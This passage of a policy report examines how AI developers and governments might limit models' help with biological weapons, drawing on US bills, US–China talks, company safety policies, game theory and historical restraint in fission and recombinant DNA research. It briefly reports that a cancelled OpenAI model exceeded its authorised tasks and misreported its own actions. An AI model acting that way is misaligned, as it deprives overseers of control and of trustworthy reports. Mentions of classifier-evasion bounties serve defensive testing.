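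Congress could close the funding gap. Senators Tom Cotton, a Republican, and Amy Klobuchar, a Democrat, introduced the *Biosecurity Modernization and Innovation Act of 2026* (2026) in the U.S. Senate on 29 January. It would direct the Commerce Department to make gene synthesis companies screen both orders and customers, as Bergeson & Campbell's *Senate Bill Would Establish Federal Biotechnology Security Framework* (2026) explains. A House bill followed on 31 August and went to committee, according to PolicySoup's *H.R. 10197 (119th)* (2026). NTI wants Congress to combine the two bills and pass the result early in the session that begins in January 2027, with binding rules to follow within a year. Even on that schedule, binding rules would not cover the whole US market until 2028.

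Europe has no binding rule in force either. The UK's October 2024 screening guidance recommends that suppliers and customers check orders, but compliance is voluntary. The European Commission proposed mandatory screening in December 2025 as part of a Biotech Act, but the European Parliament and the member states must adopt the act before it can become binding.

Broad US rules might affect suppliers abroad before other countries legislate. Hopkins (2026), in *Nucleic acid synthesis screening at an inflection point*, argues that if suppliers must screen to sell in the United States, many will screen worldwide, without a treaty. This is plausible for large exporters, but a supplier that never sells to Americans could ignore the rule.

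### Who should decide

Even where developers can act faster than governments, people disagree about whether developers should make the decision. Connor Leahy, a co-founder of the AI company Conjecture who wants governments to regulate powerful AI, compares the problem with toxic pollution. A factory has the same two advantages claimed for developers, since it knows what is in its waste before anyone else does and controls the pipe. Governments still set the limits, because the people downstream suffer most of the harm and the factory saves money by ignoring that harm.

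The comparison works less well for measurement, because an inspector can compare a river sample with a legal limit, but there is no agreed unit for the help an AI model gives a weapon-maker. A regulator would have to rely heavily on the developer's tests or acquire the staff and equipment to run its own. This is a reason to let developers make the first assessment, but not the final decision.

Several US proposals from 2026 would give the government some power to block a model. In October, The Next Web's *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash* (2026) described a bill that Anthropic had been circulating in Congress. The bill would have let the government block a model only if it showed a court that the model posed an imminent catastrophic risk. Safety advocates considered this weaker than the main bill already before Congress, and Anthropic said it would rewrite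 a passage that would have overridden some state laws.

The government could rarely prove on the day of a model's release that a biological attack was "imminent", because someone who got help from the model might need a year or more to make a weapon. If the model's weights were open, it would be too late to act after that day.

Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, went further the next month in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026). His plan includes mandatory risk assessments, outside testing, evaluators working inside the companies and government power to block risky training. Unlike blocking a release, blocking training would stop a model before there were any weights to leak or steal. But officials would have to judge a model that didn't yet exist, with even less evidence than developers get from testing a finished one.

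David Sacks, an adviser to President Trump, called this plan "regulatory capture", according to *AI leaders beg* (Axios, 2026). The term means that companies shape regulation to suit themselves. A large company can easily pay for testing and lawyers, but the expense might ruin a small competitor. Anthropic would also benefit from rules that made it harder to publish open-weight models. The leaked bill gives critics some reason for suspicion, because a company drafted the rules under which the government could overrule it.

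However, an industry can have better reasons to ask for regulation. DNA suppliers that screen carefully compete with suppliers that skip the expense, and major US suppliers have endorsed legislation that would cover the whole market. Careful AI developers likewise compete with less careful ones. A law's details are a better guide to whether it serves the public than the list of companies that support it. Large companies would find it hard to use a law against competitors if it exempted small developers and paid independent testers. A law that let large companies choose their own testers would deserve the criticism.

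### An agreement with China

Many of the strongest open-weight models come from China, and a US law would not cover a Chinese company that publishes weights there. Some people therefore want the US and Chinese governments to agree on limits.

Lewis thinks calls for an international agreement are premature. In Lewis's account, Cold War arms control worked because American and Soviet leaders remembered the Second World War and the Cuban Missile Crisis, so they saw the same danger and wanted to reduce it. China and Russia seem unwilling to discuss AI risk seriously, every additional participant makes a deal harder to reach, and verification would be difficult. An agreement would also need precise limits. States in the Missile Technology Control Regime restrict missile exports by range and payload, but nobody understands AI well enough to write lasting limits of that kind. Lewis would rather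 amend existing agreements such as the Biological Weapons Convention.

Lewis also argues that states avoid biological weapons mainly because the weapons are unpredictable and may infect the attacker, and that AI does not change this. NTI's *Trump-Xi Summit*, by Nathan Paxton, accepts that such weapons have limited military use but argues that states act on what they think their rivals intend. If Chinese leaders see the United States pursuing AI superiority while locking China out, they may also become more suspicious of American intentions in biology, and a defensive programme on one side could provoke an offensive one on the other. Paxton therefore urged Presidents Trump and Xi to start work on AI and biological weapons at their September 2026 summit.

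Paxton's argument concerns state programmes, which release decisions barely affect, so it is a reason for talks even if developers restrict their models perfectly. There is no direct evidence that Chinese leaders think this way, but companies cannot resolve misunderstandings between governments.

The talks have moved slowly. Before the leaders met in Beijing in May, NTI's chief executive, Wormuth, was convinced that the summit could reduce nuclear and biological risks (*NTI CEO Christine Wormuth on Opportunities to Strengthen Security Through Cooperation*). By September, Campbell thought a sweeping agreement to slow AI was unlikely but saw room for cooperation on the worst dangers (*The Narrow Path to a Xi-Trump AI Deal*, 2026). After the September summit, Prescott complained that both governments and the AI industry had chosen "ceremony over action" (*Trump Had the Chance to Address U.S.-China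 AI Safety*, 2026).

Axios reported in *U.S. and China agree to 'super intelligence' dialogue amid AI tensions* (2026) that the U.S. and Chinese governments had agreed to start a dialogue on AI and set up a channel for reporting incidents. When the leaders met again in Shenzhen in November, Trump said they had agreed on the need for some "joint guardrails" but gave no details, according to Thorbecke's *The AI arms race has a new front* (2026). China's willingness to talk weakens one of Lewis's objections, but the lack of details supports the objection about precise limits.

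American policy institutes mostly favour talks but disagree about how ambitious they should be:

- Brookings' *How the US and China can cooperate to reduce urgent AI risks* recommends technical discussions of a few dangers, including help with biological, chemical and nuclear weapons, and wants to keep export controls out of them.
- CFR's *How Trump Should Approach AI Talks With China* also wants the talks to cover only safety, but would tighten export controls at the same time, because it thinks China mainly wants access to technology.
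- R Street's *AI Dialogue with China* would talk and sign nothing. It cites the limits on battleships that the naval powers agreed after the First World War. When Japan withdrew in 1934, the others had spent years planning their fleets around limits that Japan no longer accepted.

The naval example is a fair warning about agreements to limit how capable a country's AI may become, because a country that complied could fall behind one that cheated. It is a weaker objection to an agreement to test whether models help with biological weapons before publishing their weights. The United States would lose little by testing its own models even if China did not, and a published model could help a terrorist attack either country. A violation would also be easy to detect, because anyone can download an open-weight model and test it, as CAISI did with GLM-5.2. By then it would be too late to recall the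 model, but both governments would know which company had broken the agreement.

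## What makes developers hold back, and what makes them release?

The fifth premise also concerns developers' motives. A developer that can restrict a model within a day may still decide that doing so would cost too much, and the applicable laws mostly leave that choice to the company.

### Reasons to hold back

A company that carelessly helps someone cause harm may have to compensate the victims. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei argues that complying with new AI laws should not exempt a company from this liability. But liability works poorly for catastrophes. Victims would have to show that the model contributed to the attack, which may be impossible if the attacker used several sources. The damage could also exceed what the company could pay. Suppose a release has a one in 10,000 chance of causing $10 trillion in damage. The expected damage is $1 billion, but a company with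 only $500 billion to lose faces an expected loss of at most $50 million. Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, calls liability a vital tool but agrees with Amodei that it isn't enough on its own.

Reputation matters most in recruitment. When candidates join Anthropic because of some responsible practice, Amodei asks them to tell the companies they turned down why. He says those companies then almost always become much more interested in the practice. He calls this a "Race to the Top" but admits that Anthropic has the most influence when it leads, and that leading speeds up the whole field. Mowshowitz thinks the recruitment effect is real but objects that Anthropic's example also encourages others to race towards more powerful AI.

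Staff can also put pressure on a company from inside, or by leaving. Nolan (2026) reports in *Anthropic hits pause on the release of its next AI model* that several prominent safety researchers have broken with Anthropic in recent months. On the day the company's shares began trading, a former employee who had resigned over safety spoke to more than 100 protesters outside its headquarters. However, employees who own shares gain when the company sells more.

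Companies have reason to fear regulation too. The US government's order kept Fable 5 off the market for 19 days, and a company could expect much harsher treatment if its model contributed to an attack. Some of the restraint is probably sincere. In *Scrapping Astra 6.1 looks like a good call*, Jackson (2026) criticises the industry's incentives but accepts that many people working on AI genuinely believe it is dangerous.

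### Reasons to release

A developer earns nothing from public use of a model until it releases the model, and the model's advantage over rivals soon disappears. *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay* (Lotz, 2026) quotes Amodei as writing that US frontier companies are "rarely more than a few months apart". A company with a three-month lead would lose about half of it by delaying release for six weeks.

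Customers also leave when a model is late or refuses too much. When OpenAI cancelled a release in September 2026, some users promised to switch to Anthropic, according to Jackson. Refusals drive some biologists to more permissive competitors, as with the virology platform that Anthropic banned.

Investors' reactions are harder to interpret. Anthropic's shares rose about 7% when the market opened after it announced a training delay on 30 November 2026, but Jackson saw signs in September that investors were responding badly to talk of unsafe models. A single day's share price is weak evidence, though it suggests that a short delay need not frighten shareholders.

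These pressures affect some restrictions much more than others. A filter that blocks help with weapons inconveniences few customers, so a company can keep it at little cost, but a company that withholds a whole model loses the revenue from programmers and office workers.

### When one developer's choice depends on the other's

Suppose two developers, A and B, each have a model that could help with biological weapons. Each can release its model now or hold it back until better safeguards are ready. The numbers measure how much each developer likes each outcome, counting both profit and its own concern about harm.

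| | B holds back | B releases |
|---|---|---|
| A holds back | A gets 4, B gets 4 | A gets 0, B gets 3 |
| A releases | A gets 3, B gets 0 | A gets 2, B gets 2 |

If B holds back, A does better by holding back too (a payoff of 4 instead of 3). If B releases, A does better by releasing (2 instead of 0), because holding back would lose it customers and the public would face the danger anyway. The same is true for B. In this kind of game, which game theorists call a stag hunt, both developers do best if both hold back, but each will release if it expects the other to.

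What A does therefore depends on how much it trusts B. If A thinks B will hold back with probability p, A expects a payoff of 4p from holding back and 3p + 2(1 − p) from releasing, so holding back is better only if p is more than two thirds. The problem gets worse with more rivals if a release by any one of them spoils the benefit. If four rivals each independently have a 90% chance of holding back, the chance that all of them do is about 66%, just below the two-thirds threshold.

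A shared rule with reliable checks solves this version of the problem even if the penalties are small, because each developer prefers to hold back if it is sure the others will. If being the only one to release is worth 5 instead of 3, perhaps because the model would win most of the market, releasing is better for A whatever B does, and the game becomes a prisoner's dilemma. A would then release even if it were sure B would hold back. A penalty for releasing would have to be greater than 2 to make holding back the better choice in every case.

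Nobody knows the true numbers, and they probably differ between companies. They also leave out most of the harm to the public, so an outcome that suits both developers may still be bad for everyone else.

### What Anthropic promises to do alone

Anthropic's safety policy used to include a promise that did not depend on what rivals did. Its *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2025) describes a commitment not to train or deploy models capable of catastrophic harm unless safeguards keep the risks acceptable. Anthropic could revise the policy, and had warned that it might if other developers did not follow similar rules, but until it did, missing safeguards were a reason to stop training or deployment.

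Version 3.0 of Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy (RSP), which took effect in February 2026, separated what Anthropic will do whatever others do from what it thinks the whole industry should do. Anthropic promises to promote the industry-wide recommendations but does not commit to following them if other developers don't. *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, an analysis by the AI governance research organisation GovAI, notes that the old policy had presented some of these recommendations as Anthropic's own commitments.

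The current text is version 3.4, from July 2026. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) sets out these differences for chemical and biological weapons:

| Threshold | What Anthropic plans to do alone | What it recommends for the industry |
|---|---|---|
| CB-1, help for people with basic training | Keep protections at least as strong as ASL-3 | Make a strong case that individuals and small teams won't become significantly more likely to cause a catastrophe |
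| CB-2, replacing scarce experts on novel weapons | Apply protections at least as strong as ASL-3 to more kinds of use, and advise policymakers on the most worrying threats | Make the same case for well-resourced groups, probably with security against capable state hackers |

For CB-1, the two columns are similar, and Anthropic expects to meet the industry standard continuously. For CB-2, they differ widely, mainly on security. ASL-3 was never meant to stop states from stealing a model. If Anthropic decided that Mythos 5 had reached CB-2, it would therefore not have to secure the model's weights against states before continuing to offer it, so that decision matters less than it would have under the old policy.

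Anthropic's reasoning for the change is essentially the same as the payoff table's. If one developer stopped while others went ahead with weak protections, the least careful would set the pace, and the careful one would lose its ability to do safety research. Anthropic says this had not yet happened but seemed likely enough to prepare for.

This argument is stronger for long pauses than for safeguards against weapons misuse. A company can run a good biology filter and still compete, as Anthropic does. Protecting model weights from a state costs far more, and a pause directly lets competitors gain on the company. Anthropic has kept its unconditional promise where restraint is a small burden but dropped it where the burden is large, which is also where a promise would have made the most difference.

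Anthropic's new policy does include some promises to delay. If Anthropic is clearly ahead, it will wait until it can make a strong case that catastrophic risk is contained. If all the relevant competitors can make such a case, it will wait until it has matched them. But these promises cover only "highly capable" models, which Anthropic defines by their ability to automate AI research. A model that could help design a new pathogen would not trigger them unless it could also automate AI research. Anthropic says it would strongly consider pausing in other cases too, but it does not commit to doing so.

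Version 3 requires more disclosure in exchange. Anthropic must publish a risk report every three to six months, and must acknowledge when the overall risk is significant, even if its own models add little to it. If Anthropic relies heavily on the argument that rivals pose the same risk anyway, the report needs approval from its board and from the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a separate body meant to hold the company to its public mission. These rules make bad decisions more visible but don't prevent them.

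Anthropic also has to explain why a model's benefits justify its risks. In its *Risk Report* (February 2026), it concluded that its work passed this test, partly because the work kept the company in a position to do beneficial things. A company that counts its own place among the leaders as a public benefit will rarely conclude that it should give up that place.

Softer goals can still produce results. Anthropic aimed to build, by January 2027, an internal method that could find ways past its chemical and biological classifiers at least as well as all the participants in its bounty programme combined. *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates* reports that the company finished in October 2026, almost three months early. The goal suited the company because it made a product safer without delaying it.

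### Clauses about rivals

In April 2025, OpenAI added a clause to its Preparedness Framework that lets it lower its own requirements in a field if another leading developer releases a model with High or Critical abilities in that field without comparable safeguards. OpenAI must first confirm that this has happened and judge that lowering them would not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm. It must also announce the change publicly and keep its safeguards more protective than the other developer's.

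These conditions do limit OpenAI, which can't use the clause secretly or match the least careful company exactly. But OpenAI itself judges whether they have been met. The spread of open-weight models could also make the clause easy to trigger. These models usually catch up within months, so one without comparable safeguards will often appear soon after OpenAI introduces its own.

Anthropic's clause can raise its standards, since the company promises to match careful competitors, while OpenAI's clause can only lower its standards. Neither clause is unreasonable in a stag hunt, where holding back alone achieves little. But two companies with clauses like OpenAI's could each lower their safeguards after misjudging the other's, and a single careless developer would release Anthropic from its promise to match the rest.

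Google DeepMind took a similar position in its February 2025 framework. It wrote that some protections lose much of their value unless the whole field adopts them, and that its own adoption might depend on what others did. Under the April 2026 version, the company still considers competitors' models when it judges the risk of a release.

xAI, which is now part of SpaceX, took a different approach in August 2025. It set a numerical limit, under which its models should answer fewer than one in 20 of the requests they are supposed to refuse. This is easier for outsiders to check than a promise to keep risk "acceptable". But it measures how often a model refuses and not how much help it could give, so a company can meet the limit by adding a filter and need not delay the model.

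### Restraint that cost something

On 28 September 2026, the day before its annual developer event, OpenAI cancelled the planned October release of GPT-6.1 Astra. Ray reports that OpenAI had already described the model as state of the art in software engineering, cybersecurity and science. *'More Deceptive Than Predecessor'* (Kanchwala, 2026) reports that the model had done worse than its predecessor on two tests, one of whether it stayed within its authorised tasks and the other of whether it accurately reported what it had done.

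This decision was costly, and Jackson credits OpenAI for it while arguing that no private company should be making it. But it is limited evidence of whether developers would hold back a model over weapons risk, because the reason was alignment, meaning whether a model does what people intend. An assistant that deceives its users and exceeds its instructions is also a bad product, whereas a model that would help one user in ten million make a weapon can be an excellent product for everyone else. The delay was also fairly short. OpenAI kept working from the same base model and released GPT-6.2 Astra on 17 November, about two to seven weeks after the cancelled version would have appeared.

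Earlier that summer OpenAI had held back even though its main rival did not. It told Axios on 7 August that it could not rule out "critical" cyber abilities in Astra, and it paused internal work that did not meet stricter security requirements (*OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities*, 2026). Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026) reported a further pause on 18 August, days after Anthropic had insisted that its own safety measures were good enough that it did not need to slow down. Both companies were preparing to go public. OpenAI's pause covered some of its most advanced training and lasted two weeks, and the company restarted a large training run on 28 August. It released GPT-6 Astra in September, so a developer could hold back alone when the pause was brief.

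In November, Anthropic delayed the start of training for its next model by at least six weeks. It wanted to improve the model's alignment and to make the weights harder to steal, which bears on weapons risk. It said no incident had prompted the delay. It is also moving more than 100 employees from the teams that build its models to safety and security work, after moving dozens earlier.

In the same essay, Amodei proposed a legally required waiting period of perhaps 60 to 90 days before a much stronger model can be used to help build the next one. Anthropic will try a 14-day wait on its own. Its safety policy similarly has the company do less by itself than it thinks all developers should do collectively.

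No leading company appears to have cancelled a general-purpose model because of chemical, biological or nuclear risk. This fits the criticism by Herzog, Berke and colleagues (2026), in *AI Is Changing Biological and Nuclear Risks; Governance Must Change Accordingly*, that the industry "has often stopped short" when it comes to restricting commercially valuable models. They accept, though, that several companies have added restrictions because they could not rule out that their models would help novices make weapons.

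The charge is fair when applied to withholding whole models, but too sweeping if it covers every restriction. Anthropic withheld Mythos Preview over its hacking abilities, and GPT-Rosalind and Fable 5 launched with restrictions aimed at biological misuse. Where the concern was weapons, companies have mostly restricted answers on a subject, or access to a specialised product with few customers, while still selling the general model.

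### Are the promised protections in place?

Even a promise that is easy to keep does little if the company doesn't keep it. By the summer of 2025, Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and xAI had all said that their best models might have dangerous biological abilities and that safeguards made them safe to release. Outside critics found the evidence uneven. Anthropic and OpenAI had published reasonable evidence for their filters, while Google DeepMind had said almost nothing about its own. xAI reported that its model refused nearly all harmful requests, but the model answered direct questions about making a nerve agent. xAI may have intended its filters to be narrow.

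The critics had more doubts about security. Anthropic changed its ASL-3 security standard on 14 May 2025, about a week before first applying it to Claude Opus 4, so that the protections no longer had to stop sophisticated insiders. Anthropic argued that few employees could steal a model, and that filters many users could evade were a bigger danger. That may be right, but critics suspected that the company had lowered the standard because it could not meet it in time. Starting that same month, the biological classifiers on its contractor platforms did not run for eleven months.

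Anthropic disclosed both of these problems, and only the second broke a promise. They show that a self-imposed rule can fail because the company rewrites it shortly before it applies, or because the company wrongly believes it is complying. Version 3 of Anthropic's policy requires an outside review of its procedures about once a year, which could catch unnoticed violations but would not stop the company from rewriting a rule.

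### Agreeing to hold back together

The payoff table suggests an agreement between developers as an obvious remedy, but such an agreement may be illegal in the United States. On 18 September 2026, four paying chatbot users sued Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and SpaceXAI on behalf of a proposed nationwide class of subscribers. They say the companies illegally agreed to slow AI development, which would give customers less for their money.

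Huamani (2026) explains in *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement* that the alleged agreement took shape mostly in public. Amodei published an essay on 12 September calling for the industry to slow down together, and the leaders of the other three companies publicly supported it the same day. As further evidence of coordination, the plaintiffs cite a July statement in which senior employees of several laboratories described "intense competitive pressure not to unilaterally slow". The employees meant this as a reason for governments to help.

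The plaintiffs don't object to a company slowing down by itself or to companies asking Congress or the White House for regulation, according to Fortune's *Lawsuit claims Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google violated antitrust laws* (2026). In their view, the law lets each developer choose to hold back but bars developers from promising one another that they will. In a stag hunt, that promise would give each developer the confidence to hold back.

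Developers that agreed with one another to withhold their strongest models might not be able to use public safety as a defence under antitrust law. In 1978 the US Supreme Court ruled against a society of engineers that had banned its members from competing on price. The society argued that cheap engineering would endanger the public, but the court held that it could not justify the ban by arguing that competition itself was harmful.

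The suit concerns the general pace of AI, and narrower cooperation to prevent weapons misuse would be easier to defend. Companies can share information about threats and tests, as they already do through the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body. A common standard for filtering requests about pathogens would remove very little that ordinary subscribers pay for. An agreement not to publish any model's weights until the model passes a biology test is legally riskier, because it keeps a whole product off the market and would hurt companies that compete by offering open models.

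The suit may discourage cooperation even if it fails, since a company's lawyers can advise against a meeting long before a court decides whether it was legal. Amodei had foreseen this problem and asked the US government to mediate talks between companies, "or at least enable" them. Legislation would avoid the problem, because developers that withhold a model to comply with the law don't need an agreement with one another, and the law would also bind a competitor that had refused to join one.

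## What did earlier restraint by scientists achieve?

Scientists have tried before to hold back dangerous work when no law required it. Physicists tried it with nuclear fission, and biologists tried it with gene splicing and bird flu. Companies that make DNA have voluntarily screened orders since 2009. Shaw, Herzog and Potter named their Asilomar Process after the best-known of these efforts, a 1975 meeting of biologists in California.

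### Nuclear fission, 1939 to 1942

The Hungarian physicist Leo Szilard worried about nuclear weapons before anyone knew how to make one. In 1933, as a refugee in England, he wondered whether a neutron could make an atom release two more neutrons. If each of those did the same to another atom, the chain reaction would release enormous energy. *Scientists with a secret*, a 1976 history by Weart, describes how Szilard patented the idea and persuaded the British government to keep the patent secret. In 1935 he proposed that nuclear physicists in Britain, America and perhaps one or two other countries share dangerous results only with each other. Leading British physicists disliked secrecy in science. They also thought his reaction would not work, and they were right about the versions he was then considering.

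In January 1939 physicists learned that a neutron could split a uranium atom. A chain reaction would be possible if each split released enough new neutrons. Szilard asked Enrico Fermi, the leading nuclear physicist at Columbia University, to keep this work secret. Fermi replied, "Nuts!" Szilard later recalled that they both wanted to be cautious, but Fermi thought this meant playing down the unlikely possibility of a chain reaction, while Szilard thought it meant preparing for one.

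On 2 February Szilard wrote to Frédéric Joliot-Curie, whose team in Paris was doing similar experiments, and said he would send a cable if the Americans agreed on secrecy. Two days later Fermi also wrote to Joliot-Curie but did not mention secrecy. No cable had come by March, when the French team published evidence that fission releases neutrons.

The Columbia physicists had found the same thing independently. They sent their papers to the journal *Physical Review* on 16 March, the day after German troops invaded what was left of Czechoslovakia. Szilard and Edward Teller, another Hungarian refugee, then pressed Fermi to hold the papers back. Fermi disagreed but accepted the majority's view and asked the journal to delay publication.

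Szilard's group now proposed that physicists keep sending papers to journals, which would record the date they arrived but not print them, so that authors would still get credit for being first. Cooperating laboratories in America, Britain, France and Denmark would exchange copies privately. Two prominent British physicists supported the plan, and a rival American team in Washington promised to cooperate. Niels Bohr doubted that important results could stay secret but went along. The main group yet to agree was in Paris, and on 31 March the physicist Victor Weisskopf cabled the proposal to a friend there.

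The French refused for several reasons. Joliot-Curie believed in open science. He and his colleagues thought a bomb was many years away, if it was possible at all. They were more interested in nuclear power, which they might have trouble funding if someone else published first. They doubted that everyone would keep to a pact when, as far as they knew, its only sponsors were two refugees with loose ties to Columbia. They also expected copies to reach Germany and the Soviet Union anyway. An American press release had also wrongly reported that scientists in Washington had already announced the French result, so it no longer seemed to be secret.

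The Columbia physicists then released their papers, which they had held back for about three weeks. On 22 April the French published an estimate of three to four neutrons per fission, above the true figure of about 2.5. Their paper convinced many physicists that a chain reaction was a real possibility. In Britain, George Thomson decided to warn his government, and in Germany, three physicists wrote to the authorities. The French publication therefore helped start official research in both countries.

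A second attempt at secrecy worked better. When war began in September 1939, scientists in Britain, France and Germany stopped publishing on fission, but American scientists kept publishing. Szilard asked the US government's uranium committee to organise secrecy. He also suggested extra pay for young physicists who gave up publications they needed for their careers. The committee did almost nothing. In April 1940 an admiral observing one of its meetings suggested that the scientists censor themselves.

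In June 1940, Gregory Breit, a physicist at the University of Wisconsin, asked the editors of scientific journals to send any paper on fission to a committee of physicists before printing it. The committee let harmless papers through and showed sensitive ones only to a limited number of researchers. Breit promised that authors could eventually publish, with the original date and an acknowledgement of their public spirit. Within a few weeks, his committee controlled what American journals printed about fission, without government participation. German troops were defeating France at the time, and Ernest Lawrence, a leading physicist at Berkeley, told Breit that he would have opposed such a plan six months earlier.

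The committee came slightly too late to stop one revealing paper. On 15 June *Physical Review* published the discovery of neptunium by two Berkeley physicists, who had not realised that it was a step towards a new material for bombs. Scientists as far away as Britain protested. Later discoveries stayed secret for longer. Researchers led by Glenn Seaborg submitted letters on plutonium to the same journal after its discovery in December 1940, but the details did not appear until after the war, according to Inference (2021). By then physicists no longer made these decisions, because the US Army had taken over the bomb project in 1942.

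The most valuable secret may have been a measurement from the spring of 1940, when Fermi and his student Herbert Anderson found that carbon absorbs very few neutrons, which made it suitable for a reactor. Fermi lost his temper when Szilard asked him not to publish this, but a senior colleague persuaded him to keep it quiet. German scientists later made their own measurement, got it wrong and gave up on carbon. They chose a much rarer material instead and never had enough of it. Weart thinks that publishing Fermi's result might conceivably have changed the course of the war. That is hard to establish, and some historians have since argued that the German army rejected carbon partly because purifying it would have been expensive. The secrecy also hindered the Allies, since British physicists continued to regard carbon as a poor choice.

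Breit's committee could hide results, but specialists could still notice that papers had stopped appearing. Early in 1942 the Soviet physicist Georgy Flerov searched Western journals for reactions to a discovery about fission that he had helped make two years before. He found none, and noticed that the leading American and British nuclear physicists had stopped publishing on the subject. He inferred that they were working on a weapon, and in April he wrote to Stalin to urge a Soviet programme. Soviet spies had already reported on the British work, so Flerov's letter was not the only reason that the programme began later that year.

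After the war, some of the scientists who had built the bomb opposed further secrecy and argued that there was "no secret to be kept", according to Physics Today's *A tale of openness and secrecy*. The historian Shapin points out that the biggest secret had been that a bomb was possible, and everyone learned that from Hiroshima. The Soviet Union tested its own bomb in 1949, with help from spies.

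### Recombinant DNA, 1974 to 1976

Time's *Doomsday* reported that scientists attempted nothing similar until 1974. By then biologists had learned to cut DNA from one organism and join it to DNA from another. They usually copied this recombinant DNA in *E. coli*, a bacterium with strains that live in the human gut, so some worried that a laboratory accident could spread new genes to people.

Paul Berg, a biochemist at Stanford University, had already faced this problem in his own work. In 1971 he planned to combine bacterial genes with DNA from a monkey virus that causes tumours in hamsters. Robert Pollack, a microbiologist at Cold Spring Harbor Laboratory in New York, telephoned him to object. Fredrickson (1991), in *Asilomar and Recombinant DNA*, writes that Berg asked other scientists for their opinions and then postponed putting the combined DNA into *E. coli*. Fredrickson later directed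 the US National Institutes of Health (NIH), which funds most American research of this kind.

New techniques soon made such experiments much easier. After hearing about them at a conference in June 1973, a group of scientists asked the National Academy of Sciences to study the hazards, and the academy asked Berg to take charge. In July 1974, Berg, Baltimore and colleagues published *Potential Biohazards of Recombinant DNA Molecules*, in which they asked scientists worldwide to pause two types of experiment. One type gave bacteria new combinations of antibiotic resistance or the ability to make toxins. The other joined DNA from animal viruses to DNA that could copy itself in bacteria. Berg and his ten co-signers also asked the NIH to prepare guidelines and called for an international meeting early the next year.

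The signers acknowledged that they had little evidence of any hazard and that scientists would have to delay or abandon some worthwhile experiments. They included Herbert Boyer and Stanley Cohen, who had pioneered the technique and had a lot to lose from a pause. Their support made the request more credible than Szilard's, since he had neither a job nor a laboratory of his own in 1939.

Many scientists disliked the request for a moratorium, but Berg and Singer (1995) write in *The recombinant DNA controversy* that everyone complied. Baltimore (2017) says in *Asilomar* that nobody knew of any violation except in the Soviet Union. All three scientists helped to organise the effort, and no one inspected laboratories, so some violations may never have come to light. Still, the field was small and competitive, and a scientist who broke the moratorium could not have published the results without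 admitting it.

The pause lasted seven months. On 24 February 1975 about 150 people, mostly molecular biologists, met at the Asilomar conference centre in California to decide whether to end it. They came from 13 countries, and Berg had chosen whom to invite. The 16 journalists present had to agree not to publish until the meeting was over.

The participants disagreed sharply. James Watson, one of the eleven scientists who had signed the 1974 letter calling for the moratorium, now wanted it to end without strict categories of experiment. Others feared that detailed recommendations would become law. On the third evening, lawyers explained how courts might hold scientists liable for accidents and how government agencies might take control of the rules. Fredrickson thinks this made the scientists more determined to reach their own agreement. The organisers wrote a statement overnight, and the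 next day only four or five people voted against it, including Watson and Cohen, who had also signed the letter.

The main principle in the statement, which Berg, Baltimore and colleagues (1975), in *Summary Statement of the Asilomar Conference on Recombinant DNA Molecules*, published that June, was that precautions should match the estimated risk. They described four levels:

| Risk level | Type of experiment | Main precautions |
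|---|---|---|
| Minimal | Hazards are well understood and very small | Lab coats, no eating or smoking, prompt disinfection |
| Low | New organisms that probably won't be more harmful than the originals | Staff-only access, no sucking liquids up by mouth, safety cabinets for work that creates airborne droplets |
| Moderate | A significant chance of causing disease or ecological disruption | Gloves, air pressure that keeps microbes in the room, weakened microbes |
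| High | Disease or disruption could be severe | Airlocks, changes of clothes, showers, treatment of air and waste, microbes tested to confirm that they grow only in the laboratory |

Weakened microbes were the most original part of the scheme. The British-based biologist Sydney Brenner led a session on designing bacteria and viruses that could not survive outside a laboratory, so that they would do little harm even if every physical barrier failed. Berg and colleagues expected these microbes to make the work safer by many orders of magnitude. They still wanted scientists to defer the most dangerous experiments, such as copying genes for toxins or DNA from highly dangerous pathogens.

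The NIH's new advisory committee met the day after the conference ended and adopted the provisional statement as interim rules for federally supported laboratories. The full guidelines followed in the summer of 1976. They required some experiments to use a strain of *E. coli* so weak that, on average, only one bacterium in 100 million would survive outside the laboratory, according to the National Library of Medicine's *Recombinant DNA Technologies and Researchers' Responsibilities, 1973-1980*. Congress considered several bills to regulate the research but passed none. The guidelines worked without a law because the NIH funded the vast majority of the research and could withdraw that funding.

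The NIH began to relax the rules substantially at the end of 1978, and by 1995 most of these experiments were unregulated. Berg and Singer report that scientists had done millions of them by then without any documented harm to public health. Baltimore now considers the original guidelines too strict. He thinks the NIH could relax them gradually because they were not law and scientists judged them.

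Asilomar can't have prevented many accidents if the technique was nearly harmless. Fredrickson objects to judging the conference by what scientists learned later. This is a fair defence of the decision, because nobody knew in 1975 how safe the experiments were. But if the danger was small, Asilomar is weak evidence that self-governance can control a serious one. It is better evidence that scientists can agree to stop, set rules under great uncertainty and loosen them as they learn more.

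### What the organisers of Asilomar left out

Critics objected during the conference that the scientists were deciding too much by themselves. On the third day, participants received an open letter from Science for the People, a group of politically active scientists. The signers, who included molecular biologists, did not believe that their profession could regulate the work wisely on its own. They wanted the moratorium to continue until the public had a larger say. The participants never formally discussed the letter at the conference.

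The organisers had also limited what the meeting covered. The historian Charles Weiner, quoted by the campaign group GMWatch, wrote that they excluded human genetic modification and possible abuses of the research, and focused "on the means, not the ends". Biological weapons were among the excluded subjects. South Seattle Emerald's *Scientists Came Together to Set Biosafety Standards at Asilomar* (2025) reports that many participants were worried about them, but that the organisers feared an alarmist overreaction. The organisers justified the exclusion by saying that the Biological Weapons Convention already dealt with such weapons. Baltimore says only that the participants left biological warfare for the future.

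Berg and Singer defend the narrow agenda as a deliberate choice. They say there was too little time to discuss ethical and legal questions as well, that applications such as altering human genes were still speculative, and that public health and safety were more urgent. Agreeing on laboratory precautions alone took the participants three and a half days and the organisers a sleepless night. A broader agenda could easily have prevented any agreement.

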